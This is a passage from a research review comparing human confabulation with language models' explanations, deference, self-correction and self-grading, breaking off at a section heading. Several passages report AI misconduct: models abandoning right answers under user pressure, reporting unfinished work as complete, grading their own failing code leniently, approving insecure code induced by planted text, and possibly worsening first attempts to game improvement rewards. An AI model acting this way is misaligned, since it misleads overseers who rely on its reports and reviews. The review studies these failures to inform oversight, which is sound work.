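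When people wrote a reason supporting their answer, their accuracy, confidence and calibration were almost the same as when they gave no reason. Writing a reason against their answer significantly improved calibration. Calibration improved slightly among people who wrote one of each, but the difference could be due to chance. Their opposing reasons often depended on the supporting ones, for instance by merely casting doubt on them.

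Koriat and colleagues think that writing a supporting reason made no difference because people normally think of one anyway. They were therefore comparing a written reason with one that people probably had in mind but did not write, which doesn't show that supporting reasons leave confidence unchanged. Testing that would require people who had thought of no reasons at all, which is difficult to arrange. The results also combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show directly whether confidence in the wrong ones changed.

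An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that people do rely on supporting reasons. Before choosing an answer, people listed all the reasons they could think of for and against each option and rated each reason's strength. Among the 62 people who gave usable ratings, confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason they gave for the answer they chose. It was almost uncorrelated with the strength of the first reason against that answer or of the first reason for the other option.

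Listing all these reasons improved calibration more than writing a single opposing reason did. People still based their confidence mostly on the reasons for their answer, but having to look for opposing reasons seems to have made them less confident overall. Finding opposing reasons was hard, and in the main experiment, 11 of the 66 people asked for them wrote only or mostly supporting ones. The researchers left these 11 people out of the main analysis, but the improvement remained significant when they were included.

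### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) applied a similar idea to a belief that people cared about. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. People usually judge the study that agrees with them to be better, and end up holding their original opinion more strongly. Telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not prevent this, but it helped to tell them to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

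Strandberg and colleagues point out that the experiment asked people to judge how much their own attitudes had changed, which they may not know. But the result agrees with other findings that vague encouragement does little. Koriat and colleagues cite work on hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think that one could have predicted it. Warning people about this bias or urging them to try harder did not reduce it, but having them write how they would have explained a different outcome reduced it greatly.

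Another approach is to ask people how something works instead of why they support it. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked people to explain step by step how a policy, such as a carbon trading scheme, would produce its effects. They then rated their understanding of the policy lower and expressed more moderate opinions about it. Listing reasons for their opinion did not make people more moderate.

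Later attempts to repeat the effect on opinions failed. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), Crawford and Ruscio ran three replications with more than 1,000 people in total. As in the original study, explaining a policy made people less sure that they understood it, but it did not make their opinions more moderate. In the same experiments, people who gave reasons for their opinions came to hold them more strongly, as we would expect if giving reasons entrenches opinions.

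### Judging their own argument as a stranger's

If people stick to errors because their own arguments persuade them, the same arguments should persuade them when they seem to come from someone else. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), using a version of choice blindness. Participants answered reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then saw answers and arguments supposedly from other people, and could change their own answers.

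For one problem, the researchers made it look as if the participant had given a different answer. They then presented the participant's real answer and argument as another person's. Among participants who didn't notice the switch, 56% rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58% in another.

People may have rejected these arguments partly out of loyalty to the answer they now believed was theirs. But loyalty alone would not explain why they were more likely to reject their own argument when it supported a wrong answer than when it supported a right one. They could often recognize their own bad arguments, but had not examined them closely enough when they made them.

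## Do models confabulate as people do?

Like people, models often explain a choice with reasons that did not cause it, but the similarity is mostly in behaviour. In choice-blindness experiments, people have to remember what they chose, while a model can usually read its choice in the conversation. Most models therefore correct a user who calmly misstates what the model chose, though they tend to abandon the choice if the user disagrees with it. People's opinions can also stay changed for at least a week, whereas a model's changed answers normally last only until the conversation ends.

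### Telling people and models that they chose the other reply

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a choice-blindness experiment on people and a similar one on fifteen language models. Both groups picked the better of two AI replies to the same message. Companies train models on many comparisons like these, collected from people.

Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies. After four of the comparisons, each person was shown the reply they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and was asked to justify the choice. People pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's link with the morning star to the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the rejected reply as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

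The 9% probably understates how often people noticed, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person mentioned it in their justification. Twenty of the 50 participants showed some awareness of the swaps, nine of them only in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the justifications weren't clear confabulations. Only 21% drew on the reply Wu had swapped in, while 34.5% fitted the reply the person had chosen. Another 35.5% were too vague to match to either.

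The models chose one reply from each of 200 pairs and gave their reasons. If a model had chosen B, the user's next message began "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. The model's original answer stayed in the context. A control condition used the same wording with the correct letter, so the false claim was the only difference.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 first called reply A unhelpful and repetitive and preferred B for turning to practical steps. After the false claim, it described A as focused and clear and criticized B for introducing a confusing tangent.

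This looks like choice blindness, but the model may have deferred to the user. In a third condition, the user stated the model's choice correctly, then said the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models that received this version as planned, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. These models can't have lost track of their choice, since the user had just repeated it.

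Wu also found that models accepted more false claims when their original preference was weak. However, Wu classed a preference as weak when the model disagreed with the people who first compared the replies, which doesn't directly measure how strongly the model preferred one reply.

### When the earlier reasons disappear

Wu repeated the calm version with models that had given only a letter in their first reply, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 now accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%, even though its letter was still in the context. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one. Six rejected almost all the false claims whether or not they had given reasons. The paper's abstract describes a surge from near zero to over 50%, which fits R1 much better than the group.

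In the four models, written reasons made the original choice harder to displace, as they did in the experiments on wrong answers. Here this was useful because it helped the models keep to what they had really chosen. In Strandberg and colleagues' political experiments, people's reasons supported the false answer instead. Wu did not ask the models to choose again after they defended the wrong reply, so we don't know whether defending it changed their preference.

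### Explaining a choice that chance made

Hiding the model's first choice would make the test more like the human one, but it might leave the model with nothing to remember. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) showed this with a guessing game. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, were told to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The software inserted that reply itself, so the text was identical in every run.

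A model computes its internal state from the text, so with identical text it could not have been holding option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. Yet when the experimenter later asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. Its answers also changed when the experimenter asked repeatedly, which could easily look like a model changing its mind about a secret choice.

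The models could keep track of a secret choice if they had one. When the prompt said the choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When asked for the number listed beside the option, they gave the correct number in all 160 cases.

In another version, the software drew a choice at random from the model's probabilities and added it to the conversation. The model's later answers matched that choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations followed it too. For example, if the draw produces 3 in one run and 7 in another, the model will explain why it chose 3 in the first run and 7 in the second, although the runs differed only in the draw.

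Such an explanation is a rationalization because it justifies a choice it did not produce. It might still describe something real, such as a general tendency to pick odd numbers, but it can't explain why this run produced 3 rather than 7. Shkolnikov scored the explanations by the option they named, so the experiment shows that the explanations followed the choice but doesn't measure how convincing their reasons were.

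A control condition gave the models a choice and a reason for it (the option was even-numbered), and they repeated that reason when asked. A model can therefore report a reason already in its context, but someone who reads only the explanation can't tell whether the reason was there before the choice or the model made it up afterwards.

### Justifying a change of answer

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, caused models to change their answers and studied explanations of the changed answers. Six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered questions, read a wrong answer repeated six times and answered again. When the repeated lines were not attributed to a speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers. They abandoned only 10.3% when asked to double-check without the lines, so the lines must have caused most of the changes.

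The researchers then asked the models to justify their new answers. Another language model sorted the 3,578 justifications into four groups.

| Apparent source of the wrong answer | Argued from the question's content | Appealed to other people | Mentioned reconsidering | Gave no reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Numbered people | 86.3% | 12.1% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Panel of experts | 76.4% | 22.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

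Like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings, the models seldom mentioned what had changed their answers. But they had been asked to justify the final answer, not to explain why it had changed. An argument about the question's content is a natural response to that request, even from someone who knows that something else influenced the answer.

The 2.9% are clearer cases of confabulation, because those models appealed to other people when the prompt had mentioned none. Hu and Qu also classify the appeals in the other two rows as inventions, but those prompts did mention other people, so some of those explanations may have been the most accurate of all. Hu and Qu treat the analysis as exploratory, and a human check of 60 justifications agreed only moderately with the sorting.

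After a change like this, the conversation contains a new argument for the wrong answer. The study doesn't test whether that argument makes the answer harder to correct.

### Naming a bias fluently

A model can also give a candid account of its mistake without good judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to a writer's age and gender. The writers were 17, 28 and 45, and the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, so a model that associated formal writing with age would get it wrong. After most of the attempts, Lee revealed the right labels and asked the model to explain its choices.

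DeepSeek V4 used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. Yet when it had no background information about the answers, it matched only 23% of them correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing. Its average confidence was 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, with an average confidence of 67%, and mentioned stereotypes in 18 of 96 explanations.

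Lee concludes that DeepSeek, the model that named the bias most fluently, was also the most strongly influenced by it. DeepSeek did assign the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 90% of trials, the highest rate of the six models. But GPT-4o was nearly as inaccurate overall, at 25%, and mentioned stereotypes in only two of 114 explanations. It is safer to conclude that a candid explanation is a poor guide to how well a model judges, since these two models had similarly poor judgement but explained their mistakes very differently.

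The models also had the correct labels when they wrote these explanations. Anyone could have inferred a stereotype by comparing those labels with the original guesses, without knowing how the model had made its guesses. Lee used only three texts and counted words without checking that every mention of stereotypes was self-criticism.

Each session was separate, so nothing DeepSeek admitted in one could affect its next attempt. The study therefore doesn't test whether a model learns from naming its bias. Lee suggests testing this by giving the model another attempt in the same conversation.

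### Attitudes that follow an essay

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. In one classic kind of experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and their opinion then moves towards the essay's position. The shift is usually larger if they believe they chose to write the essay.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested whether writing an essay about Vladimir Putin changes how GPT-4o then rates him. The model wrote an essay for or against Putin, or one about the normal distribution as a control. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge to rate Putin on four questions. Compared with the control, its ratings were about one standard deviation higher after a positive essay and about one lower after a negative essay.

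A second experiment, with 900 conversations, varied whether the model appeared to have a choice. In some conversations, the researchers told the model that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. In others, they ordered it to write one kind. Ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 2.32 standard deviations with the apparent choice and by 1.76 without it.

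About three quarters of the gap therefore appeared even when the model had no choice about the essay, a condition in which people's opinions usually change little. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may only reflect the essay's presence in the context. They interpret the extra effect of choice as a functional analogue of a human sense of self. Another model's ratings of the essays suggested that better writing did not explain this extra effect.

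Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first experiment three times in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. The model wrote the essay in some conversations, and the user supplied it in others. The ratings followed the essay's tone either way, so the main effect doesn't require the model to have written it.

They did not repeat the second experiment, so their experiments do not directly address the extra effect of choice. Instead, they argue that small changes in a prompt often have large and surprising effects. The two prompts did differ in more than choice, since one explained which essay would be useful and the other gave an order. Testing other wordings that don't mention choice would show whether choice was responsible. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues (2025) say they never claimed the model was sentient, and that new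 data invalidate their critics' evidence.

Writing an essay that argues for a position can also change a model's rating, at least while the essay remains in its context. But every essay contained both a verdict on Putin and reasons for it. Without a verdict-only version for comparison, we can't tell whether the reasons caused the shift.

### Putting words in a model's mouth

These experiments compare what models write with what people say and do. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also intervened on the model's internal processing. This work from Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested whether a model could tell that someone else had inserted words into its earlier turn.

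In one example, the experimenter inserted the single word "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's reply, though it didn't fit the conversation. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. The experimenter then reran the conversation, adding a pattern associated with bread to the model's activations before the inserted word. The model now accepted the word as intentional and, according to VentureBeat, made up plausible explanations for it.

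The earlier text was the same in both runs, so the change in the model's account must have come from its altered activations. The model seems to have checked whether the word fitted its earlier processing. This gives it more evidence than a transcript would, but it can still be wrong, as it was when it accepted a word it had not chosen.

The ability is also unreliable. In a related test, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified an artificially added concept only about 20% of the time, even under favourable conditions. Lindsey warns that even when a model identifies the concept correctly, the rest of its report may be confabulated. For example, a model might correctly identify a concept associated with shouting, then make up a description of how it stood out.

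A model may also respond to an alteration without reporting it. Wang and colleagues found that after an inserted reply, models often returned to their usual preference without mentioning that they hadn't written the reply. A clash in writing style mainly affected whether they flagged the insertion, while a clash with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had added a concept to its activations, although its internal signals reflected the addition.

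Some people show a similar split. In Wu's human experiment, a third of the justifications fitted the person's original choice, even though the person had not reported the swap. This similarity does not mean that the same process causes the split in people and models.

### Memory, motive and lasting change

A person who accepts a swapped choice may have forgotten the original or come to doubt their memory of it. A model that accepts a false claim about its choice still has the original, word for word, in its context. Wu's results suggest that most models use this record well, and that social pressure threatens their choices much more than forgetting does. A model that defends a swapped choice therefore resembles a person who does so only in behaviour. A model whose transcript or activations someone has altered is more closely comparable to a person with a false memory, because both rely on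 a false record.

People may change an opinion to relieve discomfort, to seem consistent or because they infer their opinion from how they acted. A model's ratings can shift without any of these motives, because a favourable essay makes favourable ratings more likely to come next. Essays supplied by a user and wrong answers attributed to no one also influence models, which supports this simpler explanation.

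Some findings are harder to explain by the presence of text alone. Gemma favoured an answer when told the answer was its own but not when told it came from another model, and GPT-4o's ratings moved further when it apparently had a choice. This behaviour resembles cognitive dissonance, but the experiments give no evidence that the models feel discomfort. Models learn from text in which people defend their own choices, so they could reproduce this pattern without feeling any need to be consistent.

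People and models differ most clearly in how long the changes last. The false answers in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments still affected people's opinions a week later. An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so if GPT-4o writes an essay praising Putin, the essay can affect later sessions only if the software carries some of the text over or a developer uses it in training.

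## What loosens a model's hold on its first answer?

Evidence from outside the model, such as test results, is the best-supported remedy. Deleting a model's earlier reasoning makes it change more of its wrong answers, but often to other wrong answers. Prompts that press a model to reconsider can introduce more errors than they correct.

A useful remedy has to correct wrong answers without making the model abandon too many right ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), user objections made two small models abandon initially right answers for wrong ones 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When the models were initially wrong, the same objections led them to the right answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. At those rates, objecting would raise accuracy only if a model was initially right less than about a quarter of the time.

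### Deleting the earlier reasoning

*AhaPro* tested this on rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the placement of letters stand for a word or phrase. For example, the letters M and A inside a large E make "Maine" (M, A, in, E). The test started from points where a model had settled on an answer and then identified something in the puzzle that conflicted with it. The model then continued with either all its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a standard note of the evidence and the conflict.

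| Model and context | Wrong answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning kept | 34 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 1 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning deleted | 15 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 4 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning kept | 21 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning deleted | 4 of 44 | 7 of 44 | 9 of 31 |

When the reasoning was deleted, the share of wrong answers that the models kept fell by 31.7 and 38.6 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. The correction rate rose by only 8.3 and 4.5 points, and both gains could be due to chance.

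Together, the two models kept 36 fewer wrong answers but corrected only seven more. For each extra correction, they made about four extra changes from one wrong answer to another. The earlier reasoning did hold the models to particular wrong answers, but their inability to solve the puzzle seems to have been the larger obstacle to correcting them. Deleting the reasoning also shortened the context, so the arguments in it may not account for the whole effect.

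The models also lost more right answers without their reasoning. Across all the puzzles in the table, Qwen 3.7 Plus ended with 29 right answers out of 82 instead of 27, and Qwen 3.8 Max with 29 out of 75 instead of 32. Deleting the reasoning made little difference to these models' overall accuracy, even though it made them much more likely to abandon wrong answers.

In everyday conversations, models may lose little by not seeing their earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that replacing all of those replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of later responses unchanged, as did keeping only the latest exchange. This is partly because 36.4% of users' messages made sense without the rest of the conversation.

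### Reviewing in a fresh context

A fresh context removes the model's earlier reasoning and presents its answer as someone else's text. This addresses two possible causes of missed errors at once: the influence of that reasoning and the model's tendency not to check what it wrote in its own turn.

How much starting a new session helps depends on the model. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), the model answered correctly at the start of each conversation, which then went on to include other claims. The researchers then told the model to disregard earlier claims and answer from its own knowledge. One model was right in 16 of 46 cases with the full conversation in context and in 41 of 46 in a new session. For two other models, the new session added only two right answers, out of 34 cases for one and 31 for the other.

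*Cross-Context Review* tested whether a fresh session helps a model find errors in longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and the study planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed each piece, either in the session that produced it or in a new session that contained only the finished piece. In another condition, it reviewed the piece twice in the original session.

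The study scored each review by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that the review found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer reports four problems in a piece with five planted errors, and two of the reports match planted errors. Precision is 0.50, recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.44. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by reporting everything, because precision would be low, or by reporting only the most obvious error, because recall would be low.

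The first version of the study reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, but its statistical tests used only the first of three runs.

| Run | Fresh session | Original session | Second review in the original session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.2% | 25.7% | 18.7% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 28.6% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 23.7% | 19.4% (later excluded) | 23.9% |
| Average after the exclusion | 28.6% | 27.1% | 21.7% |

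*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reanalysed the records from this earlier study, also by Song. In the third run of original-session reviews, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced them, so excluded the run. The remaining difference, between 28.6% and 27.1%, is not significant (p = 0.26), though the difference would have been significant with the run included (p = 0.043).

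The fresh session beat a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), so repeating a review in the same conversation seems to be a poor use of extra effort. But a fresh session that also included the original request scored only 23.8%, so a new session alone did not ensure a better review. The scoring may also have made the fresh session look worse than it was, because a program matched the reported problems to descriptions written in Korean, while 20 of the 30 fresh reviews in the first run were in English.

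Removing an earlier verdict from the reviewer's context may matter more than starting a new session. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), models judging other text corrected 21.6% of errors when they did not see information about an earlier verdict and 11.3% when they did. Judges warned about this influence still corrected fewer errors with the information (22.5%) than without it (29.7%). When the supplied verdict was always wrong, showing it reduced the judges' accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. But the information included more than the verdict, so the verdict may not have caused the whole effect.

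### Using a second model

A different model may know things the original doesn't, so it can help when the original is unable to correct an error as well as when it is attached to its answer. Song had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models review the same 30 pieces. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 32.3%, but this was not significantly better than Claude's 28.6% in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24.0%.

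A second model was more useful as an additional reviewer. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But GPT-5.4 may have just been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where the mixed pair could be compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

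Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, meaning the percentage of errors found by either review that were found by both. Claude's fresh reviews had a 59.9% overlap with its original-session reviews, about the same as between reviews from the same condition, and a 46.1% overlap with GPT-5.4's reviews. Changing the session therefore had little visible effect on which errors were found, and less than changing the model. This would be surprising if attachment to the original conversation were the main reason Claude missed errors.

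Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, explains why a review adds little information when the reviewer has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer. Suppose a reviewer approves every right answer but also 99% of wrong ones. Its approval raises an answer's chance of being right only from 75% to 75.2%. Further reviews add almost nothing if the same blind spot determines every verdict. Brilliant proposes that a fresh session reduces this problem even with the same model, but the paper doesn't test this experimentally, and Song's overlap figures give the idea little support.

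Whether a second model's solution improves accuracy depends heavily on which model supplies it. Reitich gave one small model another's worked solution to an arithmetic problem and had it solve the problem again. With Llama 3.2's solutions, Mistral corrected 80% of its wrong answers and kept 94% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. With Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 40% of its wrong answers but kept only 73% of its right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%.

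Other evidence favours a stronger reviewer over one that merely shares the answering model's knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. Neither had an advantage on its own answers, and Qwen, which had more knowledge of the subjects, made better predictions. The answering model's strength also matters. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses difficult maths problems, reviewers caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than errors by the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

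### Independent attempts and a vote

Taking a majority vote among separate attempts can help correct errors that arise by chance, including a bad first step that the rest of the reasoning follows. If a model has a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two options on each attempt, a majority vote among three independent attempts is right 64.8% of the time. But if its chance is 40%, the vote lowers it to 35.2%. Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, so it can't correct a misconception that affects most attempts.

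Voting among separate attempts did better than repeated refinement in the contextual drag experiments. *AhaPro* instead had a model make three separate attempts after each conflict, then had a new run of the same model choose among the answers.

New attempts can produce a right answer that a model's earlier reasoning kept it from finding, but the model still has to recognize that answer. When Qwen 3.7 Plus made several attempts at each puzzle with its earlier reasoning deleted, at least one was right for 16 of the 60 puzzles it had got wrong, compared with eight when the reasoning was in view. But it chose the right answer for only ten of those 16, so it corrected one fewer puzzle than it had with a single attempt. Qwen 3.8 Max found and chose the right answer for nine of 44 puzzles whether or not it could see its earlier reasoning. The extra attempts used roughly four times as many tokens,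 and both models still changed more right answers to wrong ones with the reasoning deleted than with it in view.

The attempts also have to be separate. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), models gave several estimates in one reply, each written with the earlier ones in context. Asking for a weight with each estimate increased the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights to average the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the harm came from the request, not the averaging.

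### Making a case for another answer

A prompt can address one-sided reasoning by requiring the model to argue for a rival answer. Considering the opposite can make people less biased, and there is some evidence that it makes models less overconfident.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had models debate copies of themselves. Since the opponents were equally capable, their stated chances of winning should have averaged 50%. Instead, the average rose from 64.1% after the opening speeches to 75.2% after the closing ones. When the debaters were prompted to consider why their opponent could win, the average rose by only 3.05 points. These figures measure confidence in winning an argument, though, not willingness to correct an answer.

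Telling agents to search actively for bugs had a similar effect when they judged whether a coding task had succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), this instruction lowered calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. The Claude model also became better at telling successes from failures (its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64). The GPT model did not, so its calibration improved because it was less confident in general. The search also more than doubled the cost of each review.

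A model may find its own argument for a wrong answer convincing. In *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered the question normally. If it was right, the researchers showed it one of these arguments and asked again, without claiming that its answer was wrong.

When given an argument for a rival answer, the models abandoned 48.7% of their right answers on average, from 17.5% for Qwen3.5 35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. A one-sentence argument was almost as effective as a ten-sentence one. When the researchers told the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session, the average rose to 55.7%. The researchers tested only right answers, so the study doesn't measure how many wrong answers a rival argument would correct. But asking for such an argument could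 greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that is usually right.

A model looking for faults may also invent them. In *MatSciBench*, self-correction replaced 342 correct answers with wrong ones and fixed 233 wrong answers. In 69.6% of those 342 cases, the main cause was that the model had criticized the answer for a nonexistent problem.

One way to loosen a model's hold on its first answer is to treat every answer the same way. *Think Twice Before Trusting* (2024) has the model justify each candidate answer before it states its confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) ask the model for its confidence in several rival answers separately, then divide its confidence in the original answer by the total for all the answers (*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*). Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer, but also reports 80% for one rival and 10% for another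 when asked about each alone. Its adjusted confidence is 0.90/1.80, or 50%. The model's high confidence in the first rival shows that it tends to accept whatever it is asked about, and the adjustment can correct for this without changing the answer.

Telling a model to ignore a misleading suggestion may not work. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that neither this instruction nor a request to reflect effectively reduced the influence of a supposed expert's figure on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It suggests giving the model information from several angles so that it doesn't depend on a single figure.

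### Evidence from outside the model

A test result or a new fact can help when a model lacks the information it needs. *AhaPro* tested this on the rebus puzzles by adding a plain description of what the picture contained, such as a large black character with a yellow star at its lower right, without giving the answer. Three models then solved 33% to 46% of the puzzles they had got wrong and still solved 87% to 90% of those they had got right, raising their overall accuracy by 10 to 16 points.

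The figures suggest that many of the errors came from misreading the picture, which distancing a model from its earlier argument would not fix. But the models attempted these puzzles from scratch, so the figures don't measure how often models correct errors when reviewing an answer.

Even a verdict on whether an answer is right can help. In the test that Reitich reworked, GPT-4's score rose from 191 out of 200 to 195, instead of falling, when oracle labels were used to choose which solutions to revise. Because GPT-4 revised only wrong answers, it must have corrected four of its nine errors. A real test keeps right answers from being revised only if it reliably passes correct work.

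When a model receives outside feedback, clearing the earlier conversation can make its revisions less successful. In *A-ProS* (2026), models wrote programs, received results from an automatic judge and had three chances to revise. A combination of GPT-5 and DeepSeek solved 40.4% of the problems when it kept the whole conversation and 29.8% when the software cleared it before each revision. A record of failed attempts and their results can help a model avoid repeating them, though the same attempts might mislead it without feedback showing what was wrong.

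However, text from outside the model isn't always evidence. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when working alone and 100 when it also saw material that another model produced to help. Rerunning the tests would reveal the broken programs, but another model's opinion might not.

### Training for self-correction

Training can address a model's tendency to continue from its own work without checking it. Kumar and colleagues introduced an early method, SCoRe, in 2024. The model attempts the same problem more than once, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded responses more likely. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes two successors from 2025. S²R trains checking and correcting separately, and ReVISE teaches the model to verify its own answers.

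Rewarding only the final answer does little to teach correction, because a model can earn the reward by getting its first answer right and keeping it. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) found that after standard reinforcement learning, at most 0.3% of responses changed a wrong answer to a right one, even when the researchers inserted a cue such as "Wait". If such a model were wrong on 30% of questions, it would correct at most 1% of its errors. The trained model also seldom changed right answers to wrong ones, because it had learned to keep its first answer. The paper proposes using pairs of responses to give the model many more examples of a wrong answer followed by a right one.

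If training rewards improvement between attempts, a model could earn the reward by making its first attempt worse. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a method for turning charts into code, first has the model write one attempt and several revisions of it, and trains only how it revises. A later stage trains both attempts together. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single solution. It first trains the model to prefer correct steps, then trains it to flag a faulty step and write a replacement before continuing.

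Some methods also try to protect right answers. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) rewards useful revisions and penalizes wrong or unnecessary ones. *Know When to Stop* (2026) penalizes the parts of a model's reflection where it abandons a right answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases in which a reasoning model did this on competition maths problems. In 54 of them, the model explicitly talked itself out of the right answer. On one counting problem, it correctly reached 220, then questioned whether it had overcounted and changed its answer to 198. Training a model to stop sooner could prevent such losses but could also leave more wrong answers uncorrected.

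## How far can overseers rely on a model's review of its own work?

A model's approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is right. Models often grade their output more leniently when it appears in their own turn of the conversation, and they often report unfinished work as complete. Training can make their reports much more honest, but even an honest report will leave out errors the model hasn't detected.

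Reflection-based oversight means using a model's critique, grade or report of its own work as evidence that the work is correct or safe. For example, a coding assistant might grade its own change to a program before anyone decides whether to accept it. The model can review its work in the conversation that produced it, or developers can give the work to another copy in a fresh context. They can also ask the model afterwards to report what it did, but then they rely on its honesty as well as its judgement.

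### Leniency in self-grading

*Self-Attribution Bias* compares three ways of asking a model to rate a piece of work. In the neutral version, the work appears in a user's message in a new context. In the same-reply version, the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply. In the earlier-turn version, the work is in the model's previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

In one test, GPT-5 wrote code to fix real software problems and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. The researchers ran each project's tests to see which fixes worked. GPT-5's ratings separated working fixes from failing ones almost perfectly in the neutral version, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the earlier-turn version and 0.89 in the same-reply version. The ratings rose mostly for failing fixes, the ones a review needs to catch.

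Models also underestimated risks. In one setting, text planted in the code files led models to write insecure code, and their bias toward their own work made them five times as likely to approve it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 when the leak was presented neutrally, but 0 when it was presented as the model's own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting models reason more before giving a rating did not consistently reduce the bias.

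In the neutral version, average ratings of the same insecure code typically differed by less than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Conversation structure mattered much more, but it did not always make models more lenient by itself. Claude Sonnet 4 still rated GPT-5's fixes with an AUROC of 0.99 when the code appeared in Claude's own earlier turn. Seven of ten models were harsher on average towards essays they had not written when the essays appeared to be their own.

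The bias was strongest when the model had written the work itself and the work appeared in its own turn. Developers who test a self-grading model only on stock examples could therefore miss the bias. They can largely avoid it by moving the work to a new context before asking for a rating, although Song's reanalysis suggests that a model doesn't necessarily find more errors in a fresh session. The bias study did not compare code alone with code plus a written defence, so it can't show whether rationales make models more lenient.

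### Judging an argument by its answer

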